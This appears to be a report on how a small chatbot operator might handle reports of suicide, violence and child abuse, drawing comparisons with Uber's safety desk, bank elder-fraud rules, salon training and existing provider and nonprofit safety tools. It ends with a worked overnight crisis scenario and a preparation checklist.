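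Transport for London had wanted Uber to report anything that might be a crime. The police worried that they would miss the important cases among so many reports, some of which they felt didn't describe crimes at all. They suggested that Uber always report the most serious allegations, leaving out the passenger's details if she hadn't consented, and report lesser ones only if she consented within seven days. Jones was giving evidence for Uber, but the complaint about volume matches NCMEC's experience with reports from AI companies.

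The owner of the study companion could adopt part of this rule. If a student writes that her ex-boyfriend has threatened to attack someone else, the owner can tell the police about the threat but leave out the student's name until she agrees to share it, unless the police need it to prevent an attack.

Airbnb has a similar desk, with a 24-hour safety line and a way to reach local emergency services from the app. In 2021 Olivia Carville of Bloomberg Businessweek described a team of about 100 agents, some with military or emergency-service backgrounds, who could spend freely to help a guest. After an assault, they might move the guest to a hotel, fly in a relative and pay for counselling. Airbnb paid guests and hosts an average of about $50 million a year, though it said most of this was for property damage. A guest may need a safe room more urgently than an investigation, and the owner of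 a homework app can't provide one. But Carville also described the team's work as a way of keeping such incidents out of the news, and Airbnb published no count of assaults as detailed as Uber's.

### How many reports, and which ones count

Uber's published safety reports list 12,522 serious sexual assaults on trips in the United States from 2017 to 2022. Sealed court records that Steel obtained show reports of sexual assault or misconduct on 400,181 trips in the same years, or about one every eight minutes.

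Lyft's figures show a similar gap. Lyft published only its most serious cases until May 2026, when it released counts for the other categories. The table combines both sets of figures, as given in GAO's *Rideshare and Taxi Safety* (2026), with Uber's. The companies' totals aren't strictly comparable, because Uber counts trips with a report and Lyft counts incidents.

| | Uber, 2017–2022 | Lyft, 2021–2022 |
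|---|---|---|
| Five most serious categories | 12,522 | 1,752 |
| All sexual assault and misconduct reports | 400,181 | 77,445 |
| Serious categories as a share of all reports | 3.1% | 2.3% |

The five categories cover penetration, attempted penetration, touching or kissing a sexual body part, and kissing a non-sexual body part, all without consent. They leave out indecent exposure, attempted touching and verbal threats of sexual assault. If a driver threatened to rape a passenger but did nothing else, Uber's published total would not include the incident.

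In Nilles (2025), *Uber's record on safety is clear*, the company's head of safety for the Americas replies that most of the 400,000 reports were less serious and not physical, and that most had not gone through the checks Uber applies to its published data. Some came from passengers who invented a complaint to get a refund. Uber publishes the top five categories because they are the least subjective. It adds that only 0.006% of the 6.3 billion trips in those years led to any report, and that reports of serious sexual assault fell by 44%.

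These points are fair, but they don't explain the whole gap. Nilles told Steel that about 75% of the reports were "less serious". That leaves about 100,000, of which Uber published 12,522. Some of the other 87,500 or so may have been false or miscategorized, but nobody outside the company can tell how many.

GAO requested unpublished figures from Uber, Lyft and a smaller company, HopSkipDrive. All three declined, although Lyft later released some. California collects assault data from ride-hailing companies. Rosenfeld (2026) reports in *California Regulators Voted to Release Ride-Hailing Safety Reports. Then They Didn’t* that the state's regulator voted in August 2025 to release safety data but still hadn't done so by June 2026. Uber plans to publish its next safety report by the end of 2026.

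### Why a company might choose the milder label

When Uber classifies a report as assault, an agent has to spend time on it, the company may lose a driver, and a lawyer can use the record if the driver attacks someone later. When Uber classifies a report as flirting, it only has to send one automated email. If the agents and the people who write their rules settle each doubtful case in the way that is easier for the company, their errors will all understate how serious the reports are, even if nobody is dishonest.

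Some of Uber's internal documents suggest that people at the company were thinking about liability. A 2021 brainstorming paper on safety standards stated that "our goal is to protect the company" and to set a tolerable level of risk. According to an internal presentation, publishing the days and times when assaults were most common could reduce use at peak hours. Nilles gave Steel a different reason for leaving those patterns out, saying that people might drive drunk or walk home instead. In July 2026 three pension funds sued Uber's executives, alleging that the executives had minimised the number of reports to earn bonuses linked to safety, according to Jezebel's *New Lawsuit Accuses Uber of Deliberately Downplaying Its Sexual Assault Problem*. No court has ruled on that claim.

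The best evidence that a desk's standards can be too lenient comes from Uber. In 2018 its London staff reviewed complaints made against drivers since 2015. They examined 1,148 accounts with complaints of the most serious kind and decided to bar 251 drivers. In 243 of these cases, the facts on file hadn't changed, but staff now gave much more weight to the passenger's account when it conflicted with the driver's. The other eight were the only cases Uber said it had misjudged under its old policy.

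The documents show that Uber had a motive to classify complaints as less serious than they were, and standards loose enough to allow it. They don't prove that staff deliberately mislabelled complaints, or that all 243 drivers were guilty. Uber does receive false complaints, and staff who believe every complaint will take away some innocent people's income.

The minor complaints matter because they help to identify dangerous drivers. In 2017 Uber's data scientists found that sexual assaults were 12 times as likely if a driver had earlier reports of sexual misconduct. The published serious assaults amount to about one in 500,000 trips, and 12 times that rate is one in 42,000. For a driver who makes 2,000 trips a year, that could mean a few per cent chance of a serious assault each year. A second report can therefore be worth a phone call even if it would justify only a warning on its own.

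Lawsuits can encourage a company either to avoid keeping records of problems or to prevent harm, depending on what makes it liable. If Uber's liability depends on what it knew about a driver, having few records about the driver helps it. If Uber must pay for a driver's wrongdoing regardless of what it knew (vicarious liability), having few records helps much less, and preventing the harm saves it money. In September 2026 an arbitrator held Uber vicariously liable for a driver's negligence in a fatal accident and awarded the victim's parents $40 million, according to Fortune's *Arbitrator says Uber was 'vicariously liable' for a driver’s negligence* (2026). More than 3,000 people have sued Uber over sexual assaults. Uber settled one federal case in October just before opening statements, after plaintiffs had won the previous two trials, according to Consumer Notice's *Uber Sexual Assault Lawsuit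 Reaches Settlement Ahead of Trial* (2026).

The owner of the study companion has the same conflict of interest when a parent complains that the chatbot encouraged a student to stop eating, and would be tempted to file the complaint as a misunderstanding. To guard against that, the owner can save the complaint in the parent's own words before adding any explanation, and ask another developer to read a few closed complaints every few months.

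### Why people don't report

Uber's employees have acknowledged that passengers probably under-report assaults because of fear or shame, or because the driver knows where they live. Passengers rated their drivers on only 46% of trips, according to a 2021 presentation, so the company often received no feedback.

Los Angeles police data in GAO's report include 249 physical assaults from 2021 to 2023 in which a rideshare driver was the victim and 95 in which a driver was the suspect. Yet drivers who report a violent passenger may worry that the passenger will accuse them in return. Uber suspends drivers while it investigates serious claims, and even a few days without access is expensive for someone who lives on fares. When Human Rights Watch surveyed 127 American platform workers for a 2025 report, about half said they feared losing their accounts.

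That survey wasn't a random sample, and it doesn't show how many drivers kept quiet about an assault because of this fear. There is little research on the question, partly because the companies hold the records. But an operator can easily remove one possible cause of silence. A student who thinks that writing about suicide could get her banned may stop writing about it, so the study companion should tell users that they won't lose their account for asking for help.

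### What bank staff learn about elder fraud

A bank teller may be the last person an elderly customer speaks to before sending their savings to a swindler. The teller can notice a stranger standing too close, or a customer who never withdraws more than $200 suddenly asking for $9,000. But for a long time, many banks hesitated to tell anyone outside the bank. In 2019 the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau studied the confidential reports that financial firms had sent to the Treasury about suspected exploitation of older people. Fewer than a third mentioned that the firm had also told the police, adult protective services or another authority.

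The Senior Safe Act of 2018 offers banks and other financial firms a bargain. It doesn't require them to report anything. But if they train their staff and then report suspected exploitation of someone aged 65 or over, the customer can't successfully sue them for the disclosure. The protection has four conditions:

- The person who makes the report has had the training and works as a supervisor or in a compliance or legal role. Certain advisers, brokers and insurance agents also qualify.
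- The report is in good faith and made with reasonable care.
- It goes to a listed body, such as the police, a financial regulator or adult protective services. A call to the customer's son doesn't count.
- To gain protection for itself, the firm must also train the staff who deal with older customers, and keep a record of it.

The training must cover the common signs of exploitation, how to report it inside the firm and to the authorities, and the customer's privacy. The Act sets no minimum number of hours. New staff must have the training within a year of starting.

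A bank teller takes a concern to a supervisor or the compliance department, which can look at the account's history and make the report, so the teller doesn't have to decide whether to call the police. Banks give tellers a modest training course, and the law protects both the bank and the person who reports.

The best-known evaluation of such a course is of BankSafe, an online programme from AARP, an American organization for older people. Researchers at Virginia Tech compared trained and untrained staff at banks and credit unions over six months. The trained staff reported more suspicious cases and saved customers 16 times as much money.

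The sixteenfold ratio is striking, but it could have been very different over another six months, because a single stopped transfer of $200,000 can outweigh dozens of small ones. Trained staff may also have recorded cases that untrained colleagues would have handled without a note. AARP created the course and has an interest in its success. The safer conclusion is that the training made staff act more often, not that it would produce a sixteenfold gain elsewhere.

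The effect of the legal protection is harder to isolate, because training, new laws and public concern about fraud all grew at the same time. The economist Bruce Carlin and colleagues compared American states before and after they gave financial professionals more power to act, including by delaying suspicious payments, and found a modest fall in suspected exploitation. That suggests the laws can help, but a chatbot operator has no equivalent of a payment to delay while somebody checks.

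### Salons and a conversation with a stranger

Hairdressers may be a better comparison for a chatbot, since people tell them about their lives without expecting them to be experts. Since 2017 Illinois has required salon workers to take an hour of training on domestic violence and sexual assault to renew their licences. They learn to recognise signs of abuse and to tell a client where to get help. They don't have to report anything, and the law protects them from liability whether they act in good faith or do nothing.

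This avoids some of the problems of mandatory reporting. A client can talk about a violent husband without setting off an investigation, and a frightened stylist can't lose a lawsuit for staying quiet. But nobody collects the cases, so the state can't tell how often a conversation leads to help. The few studies of such programmes mostly measure stylists' knowledge and confidence. There is no good evidence yet on whether their clients are safer, and research on teacher training has a similar gap.

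A trial on a different problem suggests that front-line workers might help more when they can refer people to a professional who is on site and can treat the problem. In 2018 Ronald Victor and colleagues published a study of 319 Black men with high blood pressure who were regular customers at 52 Los Angeles barbershops. In some shops, barbers encouraged the men to change their habits and see a doctor. In the others, barbers encouraged them to meet a pharmacist who came to the shop and prescribed medicine. After six months, systolic pressure (the higher of the two readings) had fallen by 9 points in the first group and 27 in the second.

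Both groups had a barber they trusted, and the second also had a specialist who took over on the spot. Abuse and suicidal despair are much harder to treat than blood pressure, so the trial doesn't show how large the benefit would be for them. But it gives reason to doubt that an hour's course would achieve much if the trainee then has nobody to hand the person over to. For the study companion, connecting a student to a crisis counsellor within the conversation is therefore more promising than reciting a phone number.

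The Senior Safe Act gives banks immunity for careful reports if they train their staff, but no law offers chatbot operators the same terms. Operators have only the general protection for honest reports, which varies with the recipient and the state. A legislature could give them immunity for careful reports to a short list of bodies if they had a record of completing an hour or two of training. The course could teach them which agency to call and what to say, though it wouldn't teach them to distinguish a joke from a threat. The immunity might make them less afraid to report.

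## Dividing the work between the operator, the model provider and a shared service

At 2 a.m., the owner of the study companion often has nobody to hand a user in crisis over to, just as a hairdresser with an hour's training often has nobody to hand a frightened client over to. There are four ways to divide the work. The owner could do all of it. The chatbot could give crisis information by itself, while the owner only checks that it did. The model provider's trained staff could take over serious cases. An independent service could triage alerts for many small operators.

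The first two arrangements exist in December 2026. OpenAI runs the third for ChatGPT, but no provider appears to offer it for suicide or violence alerts from apps like the study companion. The fourth seems to exist only as an idea.

| Arrangement | Who decides | How fast | Cost | Who reads the messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The operator does everything | The owner | Minutes if awake, hours if asleep | About 1.5 to 7.5 hours of reading a week | The owner |
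| The chatbot gives crisis information and the operator checks | The owner, by writing the rules beforehand | Seconds | Some days of programming, then perhaps an hour a week | Software, and the owner when something went wrong |
| The provider's team takes serious cases | The provider's reviewers | Perhaps within an hour | The provider pays and may raise its prices | The provider's staff, across many apps |
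| A shared service triages | The service's reviewers | Minutes, unless it is overloaded | Thousands of dollars per app each year, or a grant | The service's staff |

### What the owner and the chatbot can do between them

An owner who works alone keeps the students' messages away from other companies' reviewers and pays for no staff, but may miss a warning that arrives at night. *Relic and Gumi* (Verì, 2026) describes one way to reduce this risk, in a companion chatbot designed by a single independent researcher. In an emergency, the system would automatically message both the researcher and a contact whom the participant had named. Two people, one of them Verì, used the chatbot for about a month, and no emergency arose. One person can therefore design such an alarm, but nobody knows whether the people it alerts would respond in time.

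A chatbot that gives crisis information can help the student before anyone wakes up. In Anthropic's Claude app, a classifier looks for signs of suicidal thoughts and triggers a banner with local helplines. According to Anthropic's *Crisis Helpline Support in Claude*, this detection system is separate from Claude. The helplines come from ThroughLine, a New Zealand company that also supplies OpenAI and Google. Free Malaysia Today's *Crisis contractor for OpenAI, Anthropic eyes a move to combat extremism* (2026) reports that ThroughLine's network has 1,600 helplines in 180 countries. Anthropic doesn't send the helpline any of the conversation, which protects the user's privacy but makes them explain everything again.

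The owner of the study companion should also keep the crisis panel separate from the model. Saltz and Leibowicz note that OpenAI found its safeguards became less reliable as conversations went on, so a model may stop following its crisis instructions after an hour of chemistry questions. Ordinary software can show the same panel every time the filter flags a message. But the banner stays hidden for about two hours after it appears, which is too long for the study companion, because a student could make a vague remark at midnight and describe a plan at one. The study companion should show the panel again whenever a message is more serious than the last.

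The banner appears in Claude's app, so students using the study companion won't see it even if the owner built the companion on Claude. ThroughLine sells other businesses subscriptions to its directory, but an owner whose students are all American can display 988 for free.

Checking the chatbot's work is quick because the software can record whether the panel appeared in each flagged conversation and whether the chatbot asked about the student's safety. If both happened in 98% of the 227 weekly alerts from the earlier example, the owner would have about five conversations to read each week.

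A student can receive a perfect reply and still be in danger. Clinicians distinguish a bare referral from a "warm handoff", in which the first helper connects the person directly to the next one. Saltz and Leibowicz cite research that found warm handoffs significantly more effective than electronic referrals for adolescents with depression and anxiety. A panel of phone numbers is closer to an electronic referral, so an owner who relies on such a panel should still read every alert that mentions a plan or an attempt.

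### What a provider's team could add

In early 2026, Saltz and Leibowicz knew of no company that passed suicide cases to the police or to its own human support. Trusted Contact arrived in ChatGPT a few months later. OpenAI's trained reviewers aim to assess a possible case within an hour, but the feature alerts a friend rather than a counsellor. Saltz and Leibowicz's primer does not cover apps that other businesses build on the big companies' models, such as the study companion.

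Parts of a wider service already exist. OpenAI lets developers route warnings about an individual safety identifier into their own support systems. It also has an alert for agents, which are chatbots that can take actions such as transferring data. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* explains that this notice contains only an alert number, which the developer's software uses to fetch the category of concern and the request IDs. OpenAI designed neither channel for users in danger, but a notice with only a number would suit such cases because anyone who glimpsed it on the owner's phone would learn nothing about the student.

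Identifying the student is harder. A reviewer at OpenAI who read a student's message at 2:10 a.m. would see a scrambled label instead of a name, and would have to wake the owner to find out who she was, which defeats much of the purpose of having someone else cover the night. The owner could avoid this by letting the software release a student's contact details automatically when an authorised reviewer asks, and by telling students about this at sign-up. It wouldn't help with a student who had given no details.

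Another serious objection is privacy, because one company's staff could read messages from a homework app, a diary app and a church's prayer app, including messages from people who chose a small app to avoid a large company's attention. Providers already scan this traffic for misuse, but scanning for distress would probably flag many more conversations, because distress is much more common than bioweapons research. Staff could therefore read many private messages even if they opened only flagged conversations. Suppose the apps built on one provider's models had 100 million weekly users in total. At OpenAI's estimated rate for ChatGPT, 150,000 of them would show signs of suicidal planning or intent each week, and a filter that wrongly flagged 1% of the rest would add about a million people.

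The team would also work for a company that has its own liability to consider, as Uber's safety desk does. A narrower arrangement seems better, in which the provider's software would alert the operator and the provider's staff would read the conversation only if the operator asked for help.

Operators might also stop caring once they knew that experts were watching. A provider could discourage this by requiring each operator to give a working phone number and answer queries within a day. Wikipedia's volunteers keep reporting threats even though paid staff evaluate them, but the volunteers have usually seen the threat themselves, while a chatbot's owner can avoid looking. Some work can't move to the provider in any case, because only the owner can change the study companion's instructions or write to a student from an app she recognises.

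### Child-safety help for small firms

Small firms already get a good deal of shared help in dealing with child sexual abuse material. OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind* gives developers a checklist and advises them to start before they have every tool in place. The inexpensive first steps are to ban exploitation in the terms of service, give users a visible way to report it, and link every upload to a user. Developers should also register with NCMEC or their local hotline before they have anything to report. If a child says that sexual images of them are on the service, the developer can direct them to NCMEC's Take It Down or, in Britain, Report Remove, which help get the images removed.

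For advice, OpenAI recommends *Pathways*, a free programme from the Tech Coalition, an industry alliance whose full membership starts at $10,000 a year. *Pathways* offers small companies individual consultations, guides to writing policies and reporting to NCMEC, and sessions with experts from larger firms. It is open to employees of companies that host or give access to users' content or communications. The owner of a homework app that accepts photos may well qualify, but would have to apply to find out.

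The owner can also block known illegal images automatically with *Image Intercept*, a tool for small companies from the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity. It uses hash matching to check each upload against images the charity has already identified as illegal, and it can detect some of them even after someone has resized or compressed them. It blocks any match, so the owner never has to look at the image.

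The tool is free for eligible companies that make up to a million checks a month. If each of the study companion's 20,000 students uploaded five photos of homework a week, the owner would need about 430,000 checks a month. The IWF reports that the tool checked 12.6 million files in 2025 and found 16,339 matches, or about one in 770. Its users include an image-hosting site, so a homework app should expect far fewer matches. The tool can't recognise a new image, such as one that an abuser has just persuaded a student to take.

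ROOST, a non-profit that makes free safety software, offers a tool called Coop for reviewing flagged material. According to ROOST's *Coop 1.0*, the tool queues flagged material, records each decision and files reports directly with NCMEC, adding the IP address automatically. Operators run it on their own servers, so they keep control of the data. One company with tens of millions of users estimated that Coop had cut its annual spending on safety tools by about 95%. The owner of the study companion spends almost nothing on such tools, so would save little and would have another piece of software to maintain.

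An owner who may report to NCMEC once in several years is probably better off filling in NCMEC's form by hand. Coop becomes more useful when two or three people share the alerts, because it handles any type of harm and can require reviewers to choose a reason before they act.

### What exists for suicide and violence

No equivalent package exists for alerts about suicide, though an owner can assemble parts of one. IFTAS, a non-profit that supports volunteer moderators, points developers to the free Suicide Prevention Kit from the charity Koko. The kit detects crisis-related terms and offers resources to the person who wrote them. Koko also makes the online safety plan that Claude's banner links to, a short personal guide to warning signs, ways of coping and people to contact. But Koko has a mixed record. In 2022 it ran an experiment that sent young adults to a chatbot without warning after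 they had used crisis-related words on other platforms. An owner should find out what Koko does with students' data before adding its kit.

In July 2026, Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal, and ROOST released an early version of a free filter (Mila, 2026). It checks the chatbot's replies for encouragement of suicide or instructions on how to do it, and it can run on an ordinary computer. According to ROOST's *Mila's Suicide Prevention Guardrail*, the filter made almost no errors on 1,200 artificial examples and caught about 89% of harmful replies in a smaller, handwritten set of indirect and coded cases. The developers still need to test it properly on real chatbot replies. The filter does not check what the student writes, so it cannot detect when a student is in danger.

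Samaritans publishes guidance for online services through its Online Excellence Programme, which is the nearest counterpart to Pathways. But the owner can't send any of these organizations an alert and ask what to do about it. Calling 988 is still the best way to get a second opinion.

Operators have even less help with threats of violence. ThroughLine is testing a tool that would direct people who show signs of violent extremism to a specialised chatbot and to human services. The tool has no release date, and the company hasn't decided whether it would alert the authorities. ThroughLine's founder, Elliot Taylor, warned Free Malaysia Today that if a chatbot ends the conversation when someone discloses a crisis, "no one knows that happened". The tool would probably do little in the case of the boy who threatened Mr Harris, since nothing he wrote suggests extremism.

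The work of reviewing images is easier to share than the work of reviewing messages, because an illegal picture is illegal wherever someone uploads it. Once an analyst has identified it, computers can match it millions of times with almost no extra effort. A person has to interpret a message such as "I'm done" each time it appears, because its meaning depends on context.

### What a shared triage service would need

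A shared service would need about five full-time staff to keep one reviewer on duty at all hours, which would cost $300,000 a year at $60,000 each. If the reviewer on duty spends half the time reading alerts, at two minutes each, the service could handle about 2,500 alerts a week. That is enough for 11 apps like the study companion if each produces 227 alerts a week, at about $27,000 per app a year. With the more accurate filter, which produces 47 alerts a week per app, the same staff could serve 53 apps at about $5,700 each.

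These wages are invented, and the sums leave out supervisors and insurance. A single emergency could also keep the only reviewer on the phone for an hour. Still, the sums suggest that a service should improve its members' filters before it hires more people.

Few solo owners could pay even the lower price. The child-safety tools depend on outside funding. The British government helped fund Image Intercept, and the Dutch government pays for a similar checking service run by Web-IQ. Google, OpenAI, Roblox and Discord set up ROOST, which started with $28 million. Model providers could fund a triage service in the same way. They would benefit too, because the service would protect their customers' users without requiring the providers' staff to read the conversations.

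Some evidence suggests that central triage can be fast. At one American telehealth company, a filter that sent worrying messages to crisis specialists cut the typical wait for a specialist's assessment from nine hours to about ten minutes. About two-thirds of the filter's flags were correct. But the company knew its patients' names and already had the specialists.

A shared service might be slowest when operators need it most. Crisis Text Line, an American text-message helpline, has described midnight to 6 a.m. as its high-volume period. It answers the people at highest risk first, and a shared service could do the same. The shared service would need a time limit, perhaps ten minutes, after which an unread alert went back to the owner's phone, so the owner would still need a plan for the night.

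### One night at the study companion

At 2:04 a.m., while the chatbot's owner is asleep, a student who has been revising chemistry writes that she is going to kill herself tonight and has decided how. Her account has no name or trusted contact, only an email address that doesn't reveal who she is.

Within seconds the filter flags the message, and the software shows a panel with buttons to call or text 988 and an instruction to call 911 if she has hurt herself or is about to. The chatbot keeps talking to her, asking whether she has done anything yet, whether there is anyone at home she could wake, and whether she can move away from whatever she planned to use. It tells her that no person is reading the chat and that it can't send anyone, because she might otherwise wait for help that isn't coming. It also asks for her name and where she is, in case the owner sees the alert in time.

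If she replies that the line is busy, the chatbot can pass on the advice Anthropic gives Claude's users. She can stay on the line, switch from phone to text or chat, or try another helpline. While she waits, she can also fill in a safety plan, which takes about five minutes.

Meanwhile the software rings the owner's phone, because the message mentions a plan for tonight. The owner sleeps through it. Ten minutes later the software tries the friend who covers the inbox on some weekends, whose phone is off. At 2:20 the student writes "ok" and stops replying. She may have texted 988 or closed the laptop, and the owner can't tell which from the records. The software asks once more whether she is safe and leaves the panel on her screen.

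Every task that needs a person must now wait almost five hours, so during that time nobody looks for clues to where she is, calls the police or writes to her.

The owner wakes at 7:10, sees the alert and first checks whether the student has been back. If she had asked about titration at 6:50, the owner could write to her and ask 988 for advice, but she hasn't been back. The owner reads the flagged message and a few on either side, which make clear that she was writing about herself, then looks for anything that might locate her and finds only an IP address, which points to Tulsa.

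She stated a plan for that night and then went silent, so the owner should call the emergency services without waiting to learn her name. The owner's own 911 centre is in another state, so the owner begins by saying that the student may be in Tulsa. The rest of the call can follow the earlier script for Maya Torres, with the IP address in place of a home address. The owner should give the exact time of the message and the time zone, because the police can ask the internet company who was using that IP address at that moment. The company may trace it to a family home or a café.

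After calling the police, the owner phones 988 for advice and sends the student a short message, both in the app and by email with a neutral subject line. If the student's last message had said that she had woken her sister and was going to sleep in her room, the owner would start by messaging her and phoning 988 instead of calling the police.

If the dispatcher can't trace the address, the owner should ask which agency can and get a reference number for the next call. If the email bounces, the message in the app will still be there when the user returns. The software should be set to send the owner an alert as soon as she next logs in, because that is the best chance of reaching her and may provide a newer location for the police. If she hasn't replied by midday, the owner can call the police again and ask whether they found her.

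A reviewer at a shared service could have read her message at about 2:15 and given the police the same IP address almost five hours earlier, if the owner's software had supplied it. The reviewer would not have known her name either.

### A one-page plan

The owner can write the plan in an afternoon, though some of the software will take longer. A copy should go to whoever covers the inbox.

| What to prepare | Why |
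|---|---|
| A crisis panel that the software shows whenever the filter flags suicidal intent. Test it every month and after every change of model. | It works while everyone is asleep and doesn't depend on the model following its instructions. |
| Instructions for the chatbot to ask about immediate danger, who is nearby and where the student is, and to say that no person is reading. | Often only the student can supply her name and location. |
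| A short list of what makes the phone ring: an attempt in progress, a plan with a time, or a threat with a target and a day. | Even the more accurate filter produces about seven alerts a day, and an owner woken by every one that comes at night will soon turn the phone off. |
| A phone setting that lets these calls through at night, and a second person whom the software rings after ten minutes. | The owner will sometimes be asleep, ill or on a plane. |
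| A rule that whoever opens the alert makes the call and records it at once. | Two people can each assume that the other has called. |
| The numbers for 988, NCMEC and the child-abuse hotlines in the states where most students live, with the earlier table of whom to contact first. | Nobody should have to search for these at 2 a.m. |
| Steps for finding a student's email address, IP address and last login. | The provider doesn't have these details, and the police can't trace anyone without them. |
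| An optional question at sign-up about a trusted contact and what the owner may tell them. | A student in crisis may be unable to answer it. |
| Registration with NCMEC and an application to Image Intercept. | Approval may take time, and the owner won't want to learn the process with an illegal image on the server. |
| A link to the page for cancelling API keys, and an inbox for the provider's warnings that someone reads every day. | A stolen key can do more damage every hour, and an unread warning can end with all 20,000 students losing access. |
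| A date every three months to practise one invented case. | Most owners will face a real emergency too rarely to learn from experience. |
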